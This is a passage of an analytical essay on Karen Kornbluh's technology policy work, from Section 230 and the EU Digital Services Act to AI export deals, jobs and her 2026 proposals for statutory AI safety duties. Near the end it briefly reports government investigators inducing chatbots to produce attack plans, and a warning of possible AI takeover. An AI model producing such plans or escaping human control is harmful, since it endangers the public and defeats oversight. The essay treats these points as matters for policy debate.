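Kornbluh and Goodman never favoured simply cutting Section 230. They warned that platforms afraid of lawsuits would delete too much, and that lawsuits would not solve the problem because disinformation is mostly legal. They also opposed making immunity depend on whether a platform was "neutral", because the government would have to judge neutrality. Besides the code, they discussed two narrower changes: ending immunity for advertisements, and ending it for platforms that fail to take reasonable steps against illegal content.

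On 31 August, the German Marshall Fund (2020) turned the roadmap into a yearlong campaign, the "Digital New Deal", which added universal broadband, secure digital identities and international cooperation to the agenda.

Kornbluh had better evidence about platform design when she testified in October 2021, because the whistleblower Frances Haugen had released internal Facebook documents. Facebook researchers had created an account for "Carol Smith", a fictional conservative mother in North Carolina. Within days the platform recommended pages related to the QAnon conspiracy theory, and within three weeks it recommended an account linked to a militia. In a later article, *Disinformation, Radicalization, and Algorithmic Amplification*, Kornbluh (2022) added that 0.3% of members had sent 30% of the invitations to join Stop the Steal groups, which disputed the 2020 election result. A cap on invitations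 would be a good example of regulating a practice, since it wouldn't require anyone to judge individual messages.

Her evidence on foreign interference was looser. She told the senators that Eastern European troll farms had "targeted" 140 million Americans. In the 2022 article, she describes the farms as running popular Facebook pages that reached 140 million US users a month. That reach is serious, but it does not show that the farms targeted those users.

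The main new idea in her Senate testimony was to hold platforms accountable without creating a new agency. Platforms would commit to a code and to outside audits, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce those commitments under its existing consumer protection powers. Another witness, Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, thought a full audit of Facebook's algorithm would be too large because the algorithm affects too many groups in too many ways. She would test for particular harms to particular people. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who also testified, wanted independent researchers to get the data but opposed giving it to a government agency because of the risk of surveillance. The roadmap had allowed for giving it to either researchers or an agency.

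On 1 December 2021 Kornbluh testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Communications and Technology. She wanted to keep Section 230(c)(2), which protects platforms when they remove objectionable material. Section 230(c)(1) stops courts from treating platforms as the publisher of what users post, and in *Karen Kornbluh Written Testimony* (Kornbluh, 2021) she argued that courts had read it too broadly. She supported bills that would remove immunity where a platform's design promotes the worst illegal content, such as international terrorism, stalking or civil rights violations. She also repeated her proposal to make Section 230 protection depend on a best-practice framework, this time for preventing illegal and seriously harmful activity. This framework is narrower than the 2020 code and easier to defend under the First Amendment, but it would miss most disinformation,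 which is legal.

Two months later, in the 2022 article, she thought Congress would probably fail to act, so she suggested instead that the FTC or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, work with platforms on a voluntary code. Yet she also argued there that platforms would not change their designs until government changed their incentives.

Consumer protection law fills only part of that gap. The FTC can act when a company breaks its promises, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Kornbluh also pointed to the agency's power over "unfair" practices, which does not depend on promises, but she offered no case in which the agency had used this power to force a platform to redesign its feed.

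### Comparison with European law

Kornbluh's interest in European law began with privacy. In February 2018, her paper *Could Europe’s New Data Protection Regulation Curb Online Disinformation?* compared three approaches to online disinformation. Germany was fining platforms that left up illegal posts, and France planned to let judges remove false news before elections. Kornbluh preferred the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because it doesn't require anyone to decide what is false. Companies need explicit consent for each use of data about a person's political views. She expected few people to give it, which would make it harder for propagandists to find the audiences most likely to respond.

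She acknowledged that the law exempted political parties, that compliance would be expensive, and that determined offenders might ignore the rules. She also said the law might strengthen the big platforms, since they would be the ones collecting users' consent.

Her later plan has more in common with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on platforms' duties. The European Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, nine months after the roadmap, and in 2022 Kornbluh wrote that her approach "mirrors elements" of it. The DSA bans dark patterns and lets users appeal moderation decisions and opt out of personalised recommendations, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Clear-Eyed Look at the EU's Digital Rules* explains. The law also requires platforms to remove illegal speech.

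Kornbluh and Goodman's proposals differ most from the DSA on risk assessment. The DSA requires large platforms to identify and reduce risks including hate speech, disinformation and election interference, and regulators can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to *Are Europe’s Speech Rules Censorship?* from CEPA, a transatlantic think tank. Kornbluh and Goodman instead list practices for platforms to adopt. The European approach can deal with tactics that nobody foresaw, but it also has regulators reviewing how companies handle legal speech. Carr calls the law "censorship", a charge CEPA rejects.

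The DSA is stricter than Kornbluh's 2021 proposal because it requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, while hers depended on companies agreeing to one. O'Neil's warning applies to both, but more to the European audits, which cover a platform's duties across the whole service.

Kornbluh's proposals are closest to the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) on researcher access. Article 40 of the DSA requires platforms to share data with researchers studying systemic risks, and the detailed procedure took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the reference article *Digital Services Act*. Kornbluh supported a similar American bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation would approve research requests and the FTC would make platforms comply.

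Copying Europe's entire Digital Services Act would probably not work in the United States. Brookings' *The Digital Services Act's lesson for U.S. policymakers* concludes that most of the law would fail a First Amendment test, but recommends its co-regulatory approach, in which companies and public authorities share the work of making and enforcing rules. Kornbluh and Goodman proposed a similar approach.

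### Enforcement and retreat by 2026

In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers. The 2020 roadmap covers all three practices. The case is good evidence that a regulator can punish a platform for such practices without ruling on any post.

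Section 230 is still in force in the United States. In May 2024 the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed ending it at the close of 2025 (*House Witnesses Mixed on Proposed Section 230 Repeal*, Broadband Breakfast, 2024), but Congress did not repeal it by then. The Senate Commerce Committee marked the law's thirtieth anniversary with a hearing in March 2026. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, described the debate over changing the law as "endlessly stuck in the mud".

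Platforms have abandoned some of the practices that the code was supposed to standardise. According to Zuckerman, X ended its policy against misleading claims about election results after Elon Musk took over the company in 2022. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and rely on notes written by users. Zuckerman attributes the wider retreat to companies wanting to reduce their political exposure.

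These reversals support Kornbluh's view that rules companies write for themselves are too easy to drop. They also make her voluntary code less realistic, because it needs companies willing to sign. The FTC can no longer hold X to its promise about election falsehoods, because the company has withdrawn it.

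## Her work and views on artificial intelligence

Before she worked on AI at the White House, Kornbluh worked with Julia Tréhu on *The New American Foreign Policy of Technology*, a German Marshall Fund report on how democracies could make technology policy together. In 2022 Congress had passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy. Washington was also restricting technology exports to China. Kornbluh and Tréhu thought these policies promising but called the international economic system "not fit for purpose". In the Fund's announcement, Kornbluh said that democracies have a natural advantage in innovation but need new institutions to involve their allies and interested groups at home.

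### New institutions for allies

At home, Kornbluh and Tréhu wanted a Digital Policy Lab, where officials, companies and civil society would work together. It would help the government learn to handle technologies such as AI, share data on public investments with entrepreneurs, unions and local governments, and develop guardrails.

Abroad, they proposed a Technology Task Force modelled on the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 oil shock. Governments would share data on supplies of semiconductors, green technology and critical minerals, respond together to shortages, and settle differences over export controls and technical standards. The task force would probably be better at spotting shortages than at ending them. The energy agency's importing members must hold oil stocks worth 90 days of net imports, which they can release together in a crisis.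 The German Marshall Fund's summary lists no such reserve for the task force, and a stockpile of one kind of chip can't make up for a shortage of another.

For the internet, they wanted to build on the Declaration for the Future of the Internet. More than 60 countries had endorsed it, committing to keep the network open, free and secure. The State Department would promote the declaration in international bodies, and the United States would work against shutdowns, censorship and surveillance through groups such as the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of governments. Like the OECD principles of 2011, the declaration is not binding.

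Allies were already accusing the United States of protectionism. For example, the Inflation Reduction Act angered European and South Korean carmakers by limiting its tax credit for new electric cars to vehicles assembled in North America. Kornbluh and Tréhu's answer was "friend-shoring", which means building supply chains across friendly countries instead of bringing everything home. The task force would also give allies a place to negotiate. It would deal with export controls and standards, but its list of jobs does not include subsidies, which were the allies' main complaint.

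### The National AI Office

Kornbluh then joined the Biden White House, where she ran the National AI Office, probably the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office that Congress created in January 2021 to coordinate AI work across the federal government. She also described herself as acting chief technology officer on a March 2026 panel, according to the transcript in the Milken Institute's *AI and the Future of Digital Transformation*.

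President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. The order initially set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write testing guidelines, the Commerce Department to advise on labelling AI-generated content, and federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers.

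Departments and agencies were responsible for most of this work, so when Silicon Flatirons credits Kornbluh with leading the order's implementation, it probably means she coordinated them. That biography doesn't attribute any specific part of the order to her, and her Columbia SIPA page lists her titles without mentioning the order. Her own account is also short. In *Democracy should have the keys* (Kornbluh, 2026), the first post of her newsletter on AI, she wrote that her office "began creating a framework" to make AI serve Americans, and that the work is unfinished.

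President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. But the White House budget office told agencies that April to keep chief AI officers, and the testing institute that the Commerce Department set up under Biden still exists under another name. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) complained that the administration had renamed the institute twice and that its new testing scheme was secret, voluntary and too weak. She put the institute's budget at about $10 million a year, against the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. She also accused the administration of reversing progress on AI testing. This criticism is fair when applied to the companies' duty to report their results, but less fair when applied to testing itself, since the government still does some.

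### Exports and human rights

After leaving government, Kornbluh turned to the terms on which American companies sell AI abroad. In September 2025, she and Alexandra Reeve Givens published the article *AI must not ignore human rights*, which criticised the data-centre deals Trump had announced in the Persian Gulf that May. Givens runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, where Kornbluh is a visiting fellow. The United States had approved transfers of advanced chips to G42, an AI firm in the United Arab Emirates, and a new state-backed Saudi company had announced agreements with American suppliers. None of the announcements mentioned protections against surveillance or repression. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, did not mention human rights either.

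Givens and Kornbluh pointed out that the Emirates had used spyware against journalists and dissidents. AI would make it easier for a government to compile information on its critics, watch people in real time and control what its own AI models tell the public. They wanted companies to assess the effects on human rights before deploying a system, write safeguards against misuse into their contracts, and offer remedies to people who are harmed. They argued that the U.S. government could use access to American technology as leverage.

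They thought the necessary standards already existed in the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and the Global Network Initiative. The initiative regularly assesses how its member companies protect privacy and free expression. They suggested that more AI companies join it as a first step, and disclosed that the Center for Democracy and Technology was a founding partner.

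Their own best example shows why voluntary standards might not be enough. In a leaked memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company would accept Gulf investment after earlier suggesting that it wouldn't. He argued that a company can consistently support a universal ban on something, then reluctantly do it once the ban has failed and everyone else is doing it. A company that reasons this way needs a rule that also binds its competitors. The proposal to use chip exports as leverage is stronger, because Washington can attach conditions to export approvals. But it works only while buyers have no good alternative, and buyers could more easily get around conditions that allies did not share. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also recommended formal oversight of the Gulf deals and coordination with allies, but to secure a lasting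 competitive advantage.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *September Newsletter* (2025) summarised the article as a case for building human rights into the design and deployment of AI. The summary leaves out most of the article's criticism of the Gulf deals. The newsletter also promotes research on dark patterns in chatbots, a subject close to Kornbluh's 2020 roadmap, but credits that work to the centre's AI Governance Lab, not to her.

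### Jobs and the lessons of the digital revolution

At the March 2026 panel, Kornbluh said she thinks of AI as "a continuation, not a break with the digital revolution". She recalled that computers were everywhere in the late 1980s but did not show up in the productivity statistics until the internet connected them in the late 1990s. The damage to journalism came later, around 2007 and 2008. She concluded that the effects of AI will depend on how businesses use it as well as how powerful it is, and that many of them will be unexpected.

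Kornbluh worries about the loss of professional accountability. Lawyers, therapists and accountants know more than their clients, so they must be trained and licensed, keep their clients' secrets and act in their clients' interest. A chatbot offers similar advice far more cheaply, which Kornbluh welcomed, but it has none of those duties. She also doubted that AI would cure rare diseases unless drug companies had a reason to share data from failed trials, which they now tend to keep to themselves. Both arguments resemble her criticism that platforms replaced older institutions without inheriting their duties.

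Kornbluh was unsure how AI would affect jobs. She contrasted a report on a hypothetical economic crash and mass unemployment by 2028 with a Princeton study, which found that models were becoming more capable without becoming much more reliable, so people would still have to check their work. She preferred the second account but would not say which was right. She had learned from the digital revolution that a worse service can still win if it is cheaper or faster. Jo Jagadish, an executive at TD Bank, was more optimistic. Citing *The Economist*, Jagadish said the United States had gained 3 million white-collar jobs since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, with 21% more paralegals and 10% more radiologists.

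By May, Kornbluh was arguing that the government should prepare anyway. In *Milken-Harris Poll*, Kornbluh and Rodney (2026) reported that 80% of Americans wanted the government to start workforce transition programmes now, and that 88% of business leaders thought companies could not prepare workers alone. They also found that 68% of business leaders expected to be better off in five years, compared with only 27% of workers. Both writers work for the organisations behind the poll, the Milken Institute and the Harris Poll. The poll also did not mention what the programmes would cost, which made them easier to support.

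Kornbluh and Rodney acknowledge that the other evidence in the article is mixed. They cite a Stanford study in which employment fell 16% among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But they quote Yale's Budget Lab, which found no unusual change in its measures of the labour market, and note that unemployment was 4.3% in March 2026, about the same as before the pandemic. Their figure from the International Monetary Fund, that AI already affects over 60% of jobs in advanced economies, is weaker evidence than it sounds because it measures exposure, which includes jobs that AI could make more productive.

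They argue that American social insurance suits factory workers who spend 40 years with one employer but does little for a contract worker who needs a year to retrain. They favour updating it and report public support for wage insurance, free community college training and advance notice of layoffs. They also want more apprenticeships for electricians, whom data centres badly need. They worry that the tax system, by taxing labour more heavily than capital, rewards companies for replacing workers even when a machine is barely more productive. If AI moves income from wages to profits, the government will have less money for the programmes just as more people need them. This is a good reason to act early, but they don't say in the article what the programmes would cost or which taxes should rise.

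### From voluntary promises to law

In March 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over mass surveillance of Americans and over whether a human must stay involved in military uses of AI. Kornbluh told the Milken panel that Congress should settle such questions rather than leave them to a contract dispute. She wanted a detailed debate led by experts, and warned against "populist, feel-good policies". Another panellist, the investor Igor Tulchinsky, thought that guardrails would make American AI uncompetitive, and cited Europe as an example. But he objected mainly to limits built into the models and, like Kornbluh, accepted that legislation could set rules for what AI may do.

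Kornbluh's tone was much sharper by November, when she started the newsletter. She described AI as a problem of political economy, in which a few companies control the chips, the cloud, the models and the apps, and their interests differ from the public's. She blames "tech exceptionalism", the claim that a new technology is too different for existing rules to apply. Her examples are Uber saying it did not employ drivers, Airbnb saying it was not a hotel, and platforms saying they were not publishers. The last example is awkward for her because Section 230 deliberately exempted platforms from publishers' liability, and she had praised the framework it was part of.

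In her post of 30 November she wrote that the industry's experiment in self-regulation had failed. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had induced four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. Companies had repeatedly promised to police themselves, from a summit in Seoul in 2024 to a "morally binding" White House accord in September 2026. Some of her other examples have little to do with AI, such as the OpenAI engineer who, according to prosecutors, hid a recording device in an executive conference room.

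She also wrote about the risk that humans will lose control of AI. She cited a warning from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, of a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. She also cited a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. METR had stated this more carefully in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, limiting the estimate to well-specified tasks and calling AI's help only the likely cause of most of the speed-up. Kornbluh wrote that "the window to control AI is closing", but she did not estimate how likely a loss of control is.

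Her remedy starts with duties written into law, and she assembled it mostly from other people's bills and plans:

| Part of the plan | Examples she cites |
|---|---|
| Duties on companies | A ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI (Casar and Sanders); a working off switch for the most powerful models (Lieu and Moran) |
| Proof of safety before release | Testers assigned by the government (Beyer and Jacobs); continuous audits by state-licensed auditors (a report for Governor Newsom of California) |
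| Standards from experts | Hazard levels and matching safeguards, published within six months (Kelly) |
| A specialist agency | A regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Hamilton), with its own source of funding |
| Enforcement and liability | Suits by citizens and state attorneys general; liability for reasonably foreseeable injuries (Beyer and Jacobs) |

She called these proposals good news without choosing among them, although they differ a lot. The off-switch proposal would let a company continue research that the Casar and Sanders proposal would forbid.

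The plan is much tougher than her code of conduct for platforms, which companies would have helped to write. It also takes more account of politics. She notes that the Supreme Court has let presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reading of the law. So she wants Congress to give the agency specific duties and deadlines, with default rules that take effect if it misses a deadline, as Congress once did for hazardous waste. Citizens could sue if officials did nothing.

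These safeguards deal well with a regulator that does too little. Like those in her 2020 roadmap, they offer less protection against a president who uses the agency to target critics. An AI company that needs approval before each release would be easier to pressure than a platform is today.

Proving safety may be harder still. Kornbluh compares AI models to new drugs, but a drug trial tests a defined treatment for a defined condition, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. She quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it may deploy models whose behaviour it "cannot adequately verify". If that is true, a strict standard of proof would block those models, and a looser one would allow the risks she describes. She might accept blocking them, but she doesn't discuss the drawbacks.

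The plan is also almost entirely domestic. Two weeks earlier she had written that no democracy can hold these companies accountable alone, because they operate everywhere, and that in her experience international efforts make no progress without American backing. She describes Washington as "captured by the interests of a few tech titans" and looks to Congress and the states. But an American ban on recursive self-improvement would not stop a developer in another country, and she does not explain in the post how allies would help.

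### Generative AI and elections

Kornbluh spent years working on disinformation, but in her 2025 and 2026 writing on AI she says very little about generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) as a threat to elections. She comes closest in her first newsletter post, where she writes that AI companies increasingly control "the content people see and believe". She does not claim in that post that fake images or chatbots have changed an election result.

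That restraint fits the conclusion of Felix Simon and Sacha Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (July 2025) that people had overestimated generative AI's effects on the 2024 elections. Kornbluh's earlier work suggests a reason. If a false story's reach depends mainly on platform design, generative AI makes the story easier to produce but doesn't guarantee it an audience.

Chatbots' errors on voting questions during the 2026 midterms are a different kind of problem, because a chatbot can give someone the wrong deadline without any bots or influencers to spread it. There may be no campaign behind the mistake and no sponsor to disclose, so the tools in her 2020 roadmap would do little about it. Her argument about lawyers and accountants fits better, because it concerns what a service owes to someone who relies on its advice. Liability for foreseeable injuries might make companies more careful, but courts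 would find it hard to set damages for a lost vote.

She has written more about AI as an issue for voters. In March she guessed that the midterms would be about grocery prices and that AI would matter in the 2028 presidential campaign. After the midterms, she wrote that voters had made clear they wanted government to step in against "tech titans". Some polling supports this. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that autumn, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter federal regulation of AI, but the survey doesn't show that AI decided how anyone voted.
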